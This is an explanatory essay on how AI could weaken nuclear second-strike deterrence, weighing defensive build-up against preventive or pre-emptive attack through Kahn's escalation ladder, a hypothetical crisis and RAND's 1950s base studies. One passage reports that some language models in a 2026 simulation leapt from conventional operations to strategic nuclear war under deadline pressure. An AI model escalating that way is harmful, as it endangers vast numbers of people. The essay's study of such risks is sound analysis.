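# Strengthening defences or striking first when a rival's AI threatens nuclear deterrence

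## The choice a threatened nuclear state faces

Nuclear-armed states avoid attacking one another largely because each expects devastating retaliation. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might weaken that expectation. Suppose the leaders of a nuclear-armed state, A, believe that a rival, B, has AI systems able to search for a plan that would destroy A's nuclear forces and prevent any retaliation. A's leaders then have two broad military options. They can strengthen A's defences and arsenal until no such plan would work, or attack before B is ready to carry one out.

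A's leaders have to choose before they know whether the belief is true. A's intelligence services will probably see only fragments of B's AI programme, and B's own leaders may be unsure what their systems can do. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani imagined an AI system telling a US president, with complete certainty, where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. She asked whether he would accept the answer or wonder if the system was foolproof. A's leaders face a harder problem, because they must guess both what B's AI can find and how far B's leaders would trust it, and they might have no clear proof until B attacks.

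### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an action by convincing it that success would require too great a sacrifice or is too uncertain, or by threatening a penalty larger than the gain. Between nuclear powers, the penalty is retaliation, which requires enough weapons to survive a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage. Strategists call this second-strike capability. When both sides have it, striking first is suicidal, and the resulting stand-off is called mutual assured destruction (MAD). According to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, MAD began restraining the great powers in the late 1950s.

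The size of an arsenal therefore matters less than how much of it would survive. The United States spreads its weapons across a triad of land-based intercontinental missiles, submarines and bombers. The land missiles sit at known positions, but in hardened silos that take almost a direct hit to destroy. Submarines are by far the hardest to find. Britain relies on them alone, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, which American politics ruled out for the United States. An attacker has to defeat every part of a mixed force at nearly the same time. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who gave the 80,000 Hours interview alongside Lalwani, pointed out that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one escaped, the attacker would probably not achieve any meaningful victory.

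A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. According to Pimpale, the attacker would have to defeat launch on warning, the rival's ability to fire its missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. At the same time, it would have to find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, hit every silo, and intercept any missiles the rival still launches. Its leaders would also have to overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. In his account, such a strike was always physically possible but too expensive, so the threatened state's safety has rested partly on its rival's costs, which can change.

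A would have a great deal to lose even if B never fired. As Winter-Levy put it, secure retaliatory forces make contests between nuclear powers depend more on a balance of nerves than on a balance of power. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can push Russia only so far on matters that Russia considers vital. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that without that limit, a state holding the only usable arsenal could demand tribute or annex large territories. They also note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat credible. A's arsenal mainly protects A's own territory and survival.

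Secure forces on both sides also produce crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a severe crisis. Leaders who know that their weapons will survive can wait, and their opponents have less reason to fear a sudden attack. This stability breaks down if even one side's forces are vulnerable. If A's leaders think that waiting would lose them their missiles, they have a reason to fire early, and B's leaders, who can foresee this, have a reason to fire even earlier. Chernavskikh and Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) note that a state whose assessments suggest an imminent nuclear attack may see a strike on the opponent's nuclear assets as its best available option, and this could happen even if the assessments were wrong.

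Writers have described four ways AI might threaten a second strike. Lalwani and Winter-Levy discuss three of them. AI could combine data from many sensors to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers. It could help to disable nuclear command and control, the people, sensors and communications that leaders rely on to detect attacks and order nuclear use. Or it could improve missile defence until a rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Pimpale adds cheap mass production, which he explains using the cost-exchange ratio, or what one side must spend to neutralise each extra weapon the other side fields. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI automates enough design and production work to cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, defending becomes cheaper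 than attacking. Experts dispute whether any of these routes would work, but A's leaders face a decision if they find even one plausible.

### Strengthening or striking

Securitisation here means strengthening one's own defences and arsenal so that an attack would fail or bring punishment. Strategists usually discuss these measures as survivability, hardening or an arms build-up. Pimpale suggests more silos, submarines and mobile launchers, along with a higher level of alert. Goldstein and Salib focus on who can order a launch. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can, so an assassination might leave the arsenal hard to use for a time. A worried government could pass launch authority down the chain of command. At the extreme, it could build a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. Frelinger and Mueller of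 RAND, an American research organisation, propose a milder approach called "AGI Rideout" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks). They would make the country's AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win or slow the AI race.

So the term covers very different measures. A quieter submarine and a dead hand both make a disarming strike less attractive, but the dead hand also raises the chance of an unintended launch, as Goldstein and Salib warn.

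Pre-emption strictly means attacking first in the belief that a rival's attack is imminent. Much public debate uses the word more broadly, for any attack made to forestall a threat. A could attack B's missiles or the AI programme that worries it. Pimpale describes a range of measures against the programme, from disrupting B's supply chain and corrupting its training data to physical attacks on data centres or researchers, which he thinks would be likely to start wars. These measures are far apart on the escalation ladder, the strategist Herman Kahn's ordering of the stages by which a crisis can grow into all-out nuclear war. But A would have to take any of them before B's lead grows too large, because after that the systems A fears will already exist, and wrecking the next training run will not remove them.

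### Why most of the AI cases are preventive

The broad sense of pre-emption covers two kinds of attack, and the difference matters a good deal for A. RAND's 2006 study *Striking First* separates a pre-emptive attack, which leaders launch because they expect the enemy to attack shortly and want to strike first, from a preventive attack, which they launch because they would rather fight now than later. The usual motive for a preventive attack is a shift in the balance of power, such as the prospect that the rival will acquire a powerful new weapon. The study quotes a stricter US Defense Department definition of a pre-emptive attack, which required "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". It treats this definition as too narrow for analysis, since leaders who strike a rival that will probably, but not certainly, attack are still reasoning pre-emptively.

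Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War, is the textbook case of pre-emption and arguably the only unambiguous one in the hundred years before the study *Striking First*. Preventive attacks are more common. They include Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, although Washington called the invasion pre-emption. Some attacks have both motives. In 1914 German leaders thought that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat (they overestimated its growth), and once the July crisis had begun they also wanted to move before their enemies did. Because the motives can mix, *Striking First* places both kinds of attack on one continuum and calls them "anticipatory attacks".

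What A's leaders need to know depends on where their situation falls on that continuum. If an attack is imminent, they have to assess forces that already exist, and the hard part is judging whether the enemy has decided to strike. A preventive attack requires a forecast of the rival's capabilities years ahead, and leaders tend to fill gaps in that forecast with general ideas about the rival's regime or ambitions. They also give up more by attacking, because a distant threat leaves time for deterrence or diplomacy to work, or for the danger to fade.

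International law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence but usually rejects preventive ones, which adds to the political damage they cause. Some legal scholars have proposed allowing an attack when the attacker is about to lose its ability to stop the threat, with Osirak as the model, but the proposal was not widely accepted at the time of the RAND study. It would help A justify an attack legally, since A could lose its chance to halt B's AI programme long before B was ready to attack anyone.

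By these definitions, most of the AI scenarios in the literature are preventive. B is still developing AI that might later design a strike, and it would then have to build much of what the design called for. Pimpale expects the fall in military costs by the mid-2030s. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analyse the problem as one of preventive war. They judge the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms. They also find war somewhat more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one, so the attacker might well be the state leading the race. They consider AGI-driven shifts in the balance of power in general, and the loss of a nuclear deterrent is the most extreme form of such a shift.

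Leaders would have to hold several demanding beliefs before striking first. Burdette and Demelash, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), write that leaders would have to think AGI will shift power decisively and permanently, leaving them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. Leaders would also have to believe that force can prevent this without setting off a general war that could end just as badly. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out that some of these beliefs are already common among people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, then the race itself raises the risk of great power conflict.

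The best-known proposal for managing the rivalry also relies on prevention. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The critical essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes this as relying on threats of preventive war.

A strike by A would be pre-emptive in the strict sense only if A had learned that B had a workable plan and was preparing to use it. AI might help B reach that point sooner. A would have years of warning if the plan depended on thousands of new satellites, but might have almost none if it worked mainly through software. In that case, A's leaders could move from a preventive problem to a pre-emptive one without noticing.

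### The other meaning of securitisation

In international relations theory, securitisation has a different and older meaning. It is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. This meaning comes from the Copenhagen School, the group of scholars behind Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a political actor makes a securitising move by presenting something as a threat to the survival of a valued object in order to justify extraordinary measures, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. For example, A's president makes a securitising move by telling the legislature that B's AI endangers the nation's existence and asking for emergency powers. If the legislature accepts the claim, that shows the president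 was persuasive but is not evidence that the threat is real.

The school's members worried that talk of security could bring excessive and escalating responses outside ordinary legal and political limits, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025). How exceptional the response must be is disputed, because governments in liberal democracies do not always adopt exceptional policies after making security claims, as Floyd reports in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*. A larger submarine budget, for example, might pass through the normal procedures.

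Officials don't have to describe AI in these terms. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American statements and articles from government, technical organisations and the press. Some presented AI as a threat, with a named adversary and calls for urgent action. Others presented it as a risk to be managed through regulation and resilience. Passages about an adversary overlapped with the theme of militarisation 18 times and with regulation once. The counts are small, but they fit the idea that naming an enemy steers people towards military remedies.

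Amir Lupovici applied securitisation theory to nuclear strategy in *Toward a Securitization Theory of Deterrence* (2019). He argues that deterrence is itself a securitising move, and that a government that adopts it has to justify it. In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, Lewis-Jones adopts his definition, in which the government does this by constructing a threat as existential. Lupovici adds that a threat to deterrence can become a political tool for mobilising support for "different strategic moves". A claim that B's AI will soon cancel A's deterrent is such a tool, and it could mobilise support for strengthening defences or for striking first.

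In his dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Nathan Sears studied the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. He concluded that states repeatedly fail to act against dangers to humanity when a story about national survival prevails, because they then fear their rival more than the shared danger. If A's leaders described an AI-driven collapse of deterrence as a danger to both countries, talks with B would be an obvious remedy, but talks would be harder to propose if they described it as B's threat to A.

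It does not help them choose between building and striking, though. A legislature that accepts that B's AI threatens the nation's survival has a reason to act urgently, but that reason supports a bigger missile force as well as a raid on B's data centres. Pimpale expects that if major powers merely come to believe that AI may weaken their deterrents, they would have incentives to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning, and also to target their adversaries' AI and semiconductor industries.

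## The escalation ladder and where each response falls on it

Enlarging an arsenal, putting missiles on alert and attacking a rival's chip factories bring two countries closer to nuclear war by very different amounts. Strategists still compare such steps by their place on the 44-rung escalation ladder in Kahn's 1965 book *On Escalation*. The ladder starts with governments using the language of crisis without fully meaning it and ends with them firing everything they have.

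RAND's 2008 study *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant, so more violence is not always escalation. In the Second World War, American submarines went from sinking very little Japanese shipping to wrecking Japan's economy, yet no single sinking changed the terms of the war. The bombing of Hiroshima did, although RAND's analysts judge it less destructive than the firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier.

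### Forty-four rungs and six thresholds

Kahn sorted his rungs into seven groups, with a threshold, or "firebreak", between each group and the next. The numbers below follow the chart in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age*, which applies the ladder to Russia's war in Ukraine.

| Group | Rungs | An example | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Ostensible crisis (1) | Don't rock the boat |
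| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Significant mobilisation (6) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war (12) | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Exemplary local nuclear war (21) | Central sanctuary |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Demonstration attack on the enemy's interior (26) | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Constrained disarming attack (36) | City targeting |
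| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Spasm or insensate war (44) | None |

Neither side attacks the other's homeland, the "central sanctuary", until rung 26, but a nuclear weapon can go off well before that. On rung 15, "barely nuclear war", someone uses one by accident or without authority, or a government uses one and pretends it was a mistake. In Prospect, the historian Lawrence Freedman counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons from that rung upwards. Rung 21 is the first unmistakably deliberate use, which Kahn expected to serve more as a warning or punishment than as a way of winning a battle. By rung 44, "All the buttons are pressed", in a line quoted by a reviewer for The New York Review of Books.

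In passages the Hudson Institute has collected, Kahn argued that once a war has begun, no other limit is as clear or as easy to define as the line between using and not using nuclear weapons. He also thought that two or three nuclear explosions would erode that line, and that governments can seldom restore a custom they have broken.

### Climbing as a way of bargaining

A government can climb a rung to win the fighting or to send a message. Kahn (1970) was mostly interested in messages. He observed in *The Concept of Escalation* that, in a typical confrontation, the extra effort would often be small compared with the benefits of victory, provided the other side did not match it. Leaders hold back mainly because they fear that the opponent will react, or overreact. Each side therefore tries to show that it can bear this fear longer, a contest Kahn called a "competition in risk-taking".

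Several of his rungs make sense only as moves in that contest. On rung 4, leaders raise their own stakes so that the other side will doubt they can back down. On rung 3, they may use a solemn declaration to try to prevent the opponent's next move by words alone. For instance, A's president might announce that A would treat any systematic effort to track its submarines as a hostile act.

A side has escalation dominance if it is better placed than its rival at the current level of conflict and at every level above. Suppose A is losing a conventional naval war to B. A could use a nuclear weapon against B's fleet, but if B could respond to that and every further step in a way that left A worse off, A would do best to settle. B's advantage deters A only if A's leaders recognise it, a point Fitzsimmons (2017) stresses in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*. He adds that a government that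 believes its survival depends on the outcome may keep escalating against a stronger opponent that cares less.

True escalation dominance is rare. RAND's analysts thought NATO came close in its 1999 air war against Serbia, as Serbia's hopes failed one after another, but Serbia had no nuclear weapons. They found that an attempt to dominate more often drives the opponent to escalate in return or look for a weakness it can exploit. They considered such attempts dangerous against an enemy with even a few nuclear weapons.

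A rival's secure second strike normally limits escalation dominance. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) describes such dominance as the means to defeat an enemy at every stage of the ladder with the "possible exception of the highest", since nobody wins an all-out nuclear war. A workable plan to disarm the rival would remove that exception, and this would affect crises far below the nuclear level. Kahn wrote that the upper rungs "often cast a long shadow before them", and he expected a credible ability to strike first to matter mostly as unspoken pressure in a crisis.

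### Where strengthening and striking fall

Most of what A can do to strengthen itself in peacetime lies below rung 1. Kahn left out everyday manoeuvres that do not raise the possibility of escalation, and put a stage called "Disagreement—Cold War" underneath the ladder. RAND's study also left out arms races, because states usually have ample time to make deliberate decisions during one. New silos and submarines take years to build, so they belong below rung 1. A crash programme that A announced during a dispute would be on the ladder itself. Kahn's description of rung 6, reprinted in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, includes a mobilisation that signals a willingness to accelerate the arms race.

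Alerts and dispersal belong higher on the ladder. Sending many more submarines to sea is at least rung 6, and putting the whole nuclear force on a high state of readiness is rung 11, "super-ready status". How fast A takes these steps matters as much as how far it goes. By 1965 the United States kept part of its bomber force constantly ready. Kahn noted that the idea would have drawn heavy criticism ten years earlier, but Americans had come to see the practice as a routine precaution because it had built up gradually. A could reach the same posture over five years without appearing to escalate, but doing so in a weekend could put it on rung 11. A's leaders therefore have a good reason to start in a quiet year if they expect to need more submarines at sea.

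A high alert also makes rung 15 more likely, since Kahn thought super-ready status or a large conventional war might lead to an accidental or unauthorised launch. That risk would grow if A's leaders had delegated launch authority to local commanders.

Measures against B's AI programme start at rung 7 with lawful pressure, such as cutting off supplies of chips. Secret or unattributed sabotage fits rung 8, "harassing acts of violence", and so would the first acts of sabotage under MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that both a MAIM regime and an unrestrained AI race would raise the risk of nuclear escalation. On Kahn's ordering, secret sabotage sits three rungs below a sudden nuclear alert. The alert crosses the threshold between rungs 9 and 10 because it makes people believe that nuclear war might really happen, whereas sabotage may never reach the newspapers. A government that strengthens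 its forces in a hurry may therefore escalate further than one that commits secret sabotage.

Conventional missile strikes on B's data centres are harder to place. A's leaders would probably describe them as rung 19, which Kahn defined as a "justifiable" attack on military forces, limited enough to seem a reasonable response to provocation but able to do decisive damage. But the data centres are on B's territory, and Kahn put attacks on the homeland above rung 25, past the "central sanctuary" threshold. His examples for rung 28, attacks on property, include bridges, dams and gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium. A data centre that trains military AI is a close modern equivalent of such a plant. B could therefore place the strike nine rungs higher than A does, above both the central sanctuary threshold and the threshold of nuclear use, even though A had used no nuclear weapon.

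A nuclear disarming strike is near the top of the ladder, and Kahn described several versions. On rung 36 the attacker destroys much of the rival's force, spares the cities and holds weapons in reserve. The victim could still retaliate with what was left, but that would expose its own population to a second, annihilating attack, so it might negotiate instead. On rung 37 the attacker spares fewer of the victim's retaliatory forces and takes less care over nearby cities. By rung 38 it makes no military sacrifice to save civilians. The only higher rungs involve the destruction of cities, because the victim would probably fire its surviving missiles at cities. A fears a plan that would leave it with no surviving missiles.

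### Where AI fits the ladder badly

Kahn's rungs are acts that the other side can usually see, and most of them happen in a crisis. Training an AI model is usually hard for the other side to see, and it mostly happens outside a crisis. B's engineers could spend a year improving a system that analyses sensor data without sending any signal, breaking any law or moving any ships, and B's leaders would sincerely say that they had done nothing to A.

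A's leaders might see B's software very differently. Kahn's rung 24, "unusual, provocative and significant countermeasures", covers redeployments or manoeuvres that shift the balance of power, for example by making the opponent more vulnerable to attack. He placed this rung above the first deliberate nuclear use. If B's software made A's submarines easier to find, it would affect A in the same way as a rung 24 manoeuvre, even though B's action would be below rung 1.

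AI might also merge steps that Kahn kept apart. Rung 34 is a "slow-motion counterforce war", in which each side wears down the other's weapons over weeks or months by hunting submarines and uncovering hidden missiles. The slow pace gives both governments time to notice and stop. If AI let B find these weapons in peacetime, B could go almost directly to a disarming strike. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) argues more generally that AI is creating new rungs and shortcuts between the old ones.

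A software advantage is also hard to use in bargaining. B can parade a missile or send a fleet past A's coast, but it would struggle to demonstrate a tracking system without helping A to defeat it. B might therefore hold real dominance that does not deter A because A does not know about it. A's leaders could equally give way, or lash out, over a capability that B does not have.

Governments misjudged each other's escalation thresholds long before AI. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign in Bosnia, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target only because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the war's first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. In 1950 American leaders dismissed the possibility that China would enter the Korean War. Historians long believed that China acted because United Nations troops were nearing its border at the Yalu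 river, but later research in Chinese records suggests that Beijing's threshold was the 38th parallel, much further south. RAND's analysts use both cases to show that one side's threshold can be invisible to the other. Newer weapons leave governments with less precedent for judging these thresholds. Fitzsimmons asks whether a Russian cyberattack on the American power grid would be more or less escalatory than missile strikes on bases in Europe, and there is no agreed ranking that would settle the question.

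### Whether fear would make a state skip rungs

A state that climbs one rung at a time assumes it will still be able to deter its opponent tomorrow, even if that opponent is better armed or more patient. If A's leaders expected to lose their second-strike capability, they might drop that assumption and feel pressure to fire early, which strategists call "use it or lose it".

Johnson's 2024 article quotes Glenn Snyder, who wrote in 1961 that events such as losing a limited conventional war could sharply raise the "cost and risk of not striking first". In the 1980s Barry Posen described how this could happen. In a conventional war in Europe, NATO might attack Soviet radars and missile submarines for ordinary military reasons, and Soviet leaders, seeing that they were losing their warning system and their safest weapons, might use nuclear weapons while they still could. Johnson adds a psychological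 argument from prospect theory, the finding that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. A already has a secure deterrent, so its leaders would be trying to avoid a loss.

There are two reasons to doubt, however, that A would go straight to the top of the ladder. First, losing its own second strike would not enable A to disarm B. As long as B could retaliate, a large nuclear attack by A would be as suicidal as before, and A would be accepting certain destruction to avoid destruction it only feared. Second, Posen's Soviet leaders lose submarines by the day, while in most versions of the AI case A faces a decline over years and could spend that time building up its forces. The pressure to use its weapons or lose them would become acute only if the decline were sudden or came to light during a crisis.

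There is little direct evidence on whether states climb the ladder in order, because no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. In Ukraine, according to the article in Georgetown Security Studies Review, the first eight months of fighting followed Kahn's order fairly closely, but both sides skipped a handful of rungs or reached them late. Simulation results differ. Some of the language models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) jumped from conventional operations to strategic nuclear war under deadline pressure. In Leo Keay's simulations, described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, nuclear use was usually limited and came when a side faced regional defeat. If A is frightened, it seems more likely to skip part of the ladder than all of it. It might go straight from a diplomatic protest to a conventional strike on B's data centres, or from normal readiness to launch on warning, because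 either step could reduce the danger to its deterrent without requiring it to win a nuclear war.

### A crisis, rung by rung

Suppose A's intelligence service reports that B has trained a system far better than its predecessors at combining data from satellites and underwater sensors. The analysts cannot tell whether the system can find submarines reliably. Both countries are still below rung 1.

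A normally keeps a third of its missile submarines at sea. Its leaders now order most of the others to leave port within a week. They don't explain why, because an honest explanation would reveal that they think the submarines are vulnerable. They see the order as a precaution, a quiet version of **rung 6**, significant mobilisation. B's leaders don't know what has frightened A. They see a nuclear fleet leaving harbour when there is no crisis, and one obvious explanation is that A plans to attack and wants to protect its submarines from retaliation. They place A on **rung 11**, super-ready status.

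B puts its own missiles on alert, which takes it to rung 11 as well. It also sends ships and aircraft to follow A's submarines with the help of the new system. B's admirals consider this ordinary tracking, but A's leaders see their vulnerability increasing by the hour, as on **rung 24**, and take it as proof that the first intelligence report was right.

The two governments begin talking about the AI only now. A publicly demands that B shut the system down and admit inspectors, which is a solemn declaration (**rung 3**). B refuses and announces that its fleet will stay where it is, which hardens both positions (**rung 4**). These rungs are lower than those the two countries have already reached, so the crisis has not followed Kahn's order. The statements have not calmed the crisis either, because each side interprets them in light of the other's military movements.

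A then sabotages the computing centre that runs the system. A's leaders consider this **rung 8**, a limited and deniable act that will buy time. But B also uses the centre to process early-warning data, so it loses some of its ability to detect incoming missiles while A's submarines are at sea. Kahn described **rung 35**, a limited salvo against the rival's forces, as especially likely to hit weak links at the outbreak of a war. B's leaders cannot rule out that the sabotage is preparation for such a salvo.

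B's leaders deliver a nuclear ultimatum, **rung 16**, warning that B will respond with nuclear weapons if A interferes with its warning system again. Both governments begin evacuating their largest cities, **rung 17**, and each suspects the other of preparing for war. A's leaders then learn that B will have the warning system running again within days. If they fire conventional missiles at it, they will call the strike **rung 19**. B may call it **rung 28**, or may assume that nuclear warheads are following. B's leaders, who had no intention of attacking anyone a month earlier, would then have to choose between waiting and launching an unrestrained attack on A's nuclear forces, **rung 38**.

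Either side could have de-escalated at several points. The best opportunity came at the start, when A could have spread the submarine departures over some months or told B privately what worried it. RAND's analysts recommend this sort of clarification but explain why governments avoid it. In the 1980s an American academic could warn that a conventional war might expose Soviet submarines, but it would have been unthinkable for Soviet leaders to say so themselves.

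### What the ladder leaves out

In this crisis each government chose its own steps but could not choose where they led. That was the central concern of Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work on bargaining shaped Cold War strategy alongside Kahn's. When both sides have a secure second strike, neither can credibly threaten to start an all-out nuclear war on purpose. But a government can credibly take a step that might get out of hand, which Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. On this view, a step on a low rung is dangerous more for the escalation it may set off than for the act itself. Schelling also modelled how two sides' fears of attack can feed each other.

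Kahn and Schelling agreed that crises are contests in risk-taking, and their dispute is partly one of emphasis, but it has practical consequences. Johnson's 2024 article contrasts a "red-line" model, in which the fear of nuclear war reliably limits smaller clashes, with a "brinkmanship" model, in which every clash carries some risk of nuclear war that neither side can remove. A government that believed the first model could treat sabotage as safe because it sits on rung 8, while one that believed the second would want to know what else B runs on the same computers. Better technology may not help much. Robert Jervis compared such improvements to giving drivers in a game of chicken better brakes, which would lead them to drive faster to frighten each other as much as before.

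RAND's analysts object to Kahn's metaphor because "you cannot fall up a ladder." People climb ladders on purpose, but wars also escalate by mistake. The analysts prefer to picture leaders crossing the face of a ravine, with all-out war at the bottom, and suggest that Europe's statesmen attempted this in July 1914 when they could barely see. In August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by accident, Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. This was accidental escalation, because nobody had ordered the first bombing of London. In inadvertent escalation, leaders order the act but don't realise that it crosses the other side's threshold, as when A sent its submarines to sea. Threats cannot prevent this, because fear of the consequences can restrain leaders only once they know they are escalating.

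In a 2021 article, Johnson examines how AI would affect the three causes of inadvertent escalation that Posen identified. The first is the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. AI worsens it by improving conventional weapons and sensors that a rival may see as aimed at its nuclear forces. The second is the confusion of war, in which leaders may have more information, some of it false, and less time to judge it. The third is offensive military doctrine, because plans for fast strikes on an enemy's command systems can look like the start of a disarming attack. Johnson supports these claims with theory and historical analogy. In a later article, he uses fictional scenarios of a war over Taiwan as illustrations, not forecasts. The articles show that AI could lead to unintended nuclear war by these routes, but they give no way to estimate how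 likely that is.

A rung number can't serve as an estimate of risk either. RAND's *Understanding Escalation* identifies 15 factors that raise or lower the risk of a given action and concludes that no single number can express it. A strike on rung 38 is not twice as dangerous as one on rung 19, and the same alert might go unnoticed one year and cause panic in another.

Kahn would have accepted much of this. He called the ladder a "methodological device" for listing a strategist's options and studying how crises grow and shrink, and wrote that its paths were not "necessarily or inexorably to be followed". He thought a lift stopping at the seven floors of a department store would be an equally useful image. He also conceded that history and circumstances could move rungs up or down. He listed objections to the upper rungs, including that they assume leaders are rational and neglect ambiguity.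 Modern researchers often use far fewer steps. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave language models five options, from no escalation to nuclear use.

Kahn made his ladder detailed to show leaders how many choices lay between doing nothing and destroying everything. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes, he complained that Americans were too reluctant to use moderate force for limited aims and too ready, once committed, to use "extravagant and uncontrolled force". He used to ask audiences what the president should do if a Soviet missile obliterated New York City. He recalled that around 1960 overwhelming majorities would have chosen an all-out or very large attack without any investigation. By 1965 most people said the president should get on the hot line to Moscow.

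## The case for strengthening defences and arsenals

To attack B's AI programme, A's leaders would need to know what the AI can do, where it runs and how soon B could act on its plans. A mistake about any of these could start a needless war. Strengthening A's own forces takes much less knowledge, and if B's AI turned out to be harmless, A would only have wasted some money. If enough of A's forces would survive any attack B could mount, including one devised by its AI, B would gain nothing by striking first, and A would have no reason to strike first either.

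### Bombers on the ground

In the early 1950s American deterrence depended on the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which stood unprotected on fairly few airfields. In 1951 the Air Staff asked RAND how well the bombers would survive an atomic attack. The resulting study, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), compared bases by their distance from Soviet targets, from American supplies and from the places where Soviet attacks could start. A base near the Soviet Union shortened the trip for both American and Soviet bombers, so the study counted the aircraft SAC would probably lose on the ground as part of the cost of a base.

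RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) gave more attention to bases in the United States and to the long-range missiles that American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have by 1960 or 1961. It found that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent any large retaliation, even if Soviet forces were weaker than the intelligence estimates. Buying more bombers would not solve the problem, since one atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a great many modern ones on the ground. Some American war games had hidden this weakness because their designers assumed that warning would arrive, and often sent the Soviet bombers into the American defences instead of around them.

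The report recommended about fifty measures, including moving SAC's bases inland behind a longer radar line, getting its aircraft into the air faster, preparing spare airfields for use after an attack, and building shelters for aircraft and crews. The programme would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. RAND's analysts thought spending that share was vital at every budget and force size they studied.

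They also considered pre-emption and rejected it. American leaders would need so much time and consultation to decide on an attack that their plans might leak. The United States would need a protected force in any case, to deter the Soviet Union while preparing to attack. A large but unprotected force would invite attack, because the enemy "could win if and only if he struck first". The Soviet Union could also protect its own bombers, so the United States could not be sure of destroying them in a first strike.

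RAND's analysts could at least estimate the range of a Soviet bomber, whereas A's leaders cannot list the plans that B's AI might produce. But the analysts looked for measures that would help against a wide variety of possible attacks, rather than guessing which one the Soviet Union would choose. They also began work before the Soviet Union had missiles that could arrive with almost no warning. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, found that the defences then planned would be useless against such missiles. Two years later RAND asked for an immediate commitment of less than $60 million for work that would take a long time, such as research, prototypes and diplomatic negotiations. A could likewise start with whatever takes longest and decide on the rest as it learns more about B's AI.

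RAND's analysts thought A would need to do more than keep B unsure whether B's plan would work. They cited Pearl Harbor. In 1941 Japanese planners debated whether the attack had a 60 or a 40 per cent chance of success. Most leaned towards the lower figure, but Japan went ahead. American officers had thought the Japanese would find such risks too great.

Adding weapons makes an arsenal harder to destroy, but how much harder depends on whether they could all be lost to the same cause. Suppose A has ten submarines at sea and B has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, B has a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), which is as good as the better of the two Japanese estimates. With twenty submarines, B's chance falls to 36 per cent. But the chances might not be independent, because one advance in detection could expose every submarine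 at once. The second ten would then add very little. A mixed force like the American triad is less exposed to a single advance.

### Measures that only protect

The table lists the main measures. The times are rough, because they depend on what A already owns.

| Measure | Main threat it answers | Time to take effect | Does it help A to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal and mobility | AI that finds hidden weapons | Days or weeks with existing forces, years with new ones | Not by itself |
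| Decoys and deception | AI that finds hidden weapons | Days for random movements, months or years for decoys | No |
| Hardening | Cheap mass production of attacking weapons | Years | No |
| Isolated and redundant command | Disabling of command and control | Months or years | Very little |
| More warheads | Better missile defence | Months if they are in storage, otherwise years | Yes |
| Varied means of delivery | Better missile defence, and AI that finds hidden weapons | Many years | Yes |
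| Missile defence | Cheap mass production of attacking weapons | Years | It depends on what A defends |
| AI used for defence | All four routes | Months for software | Often |

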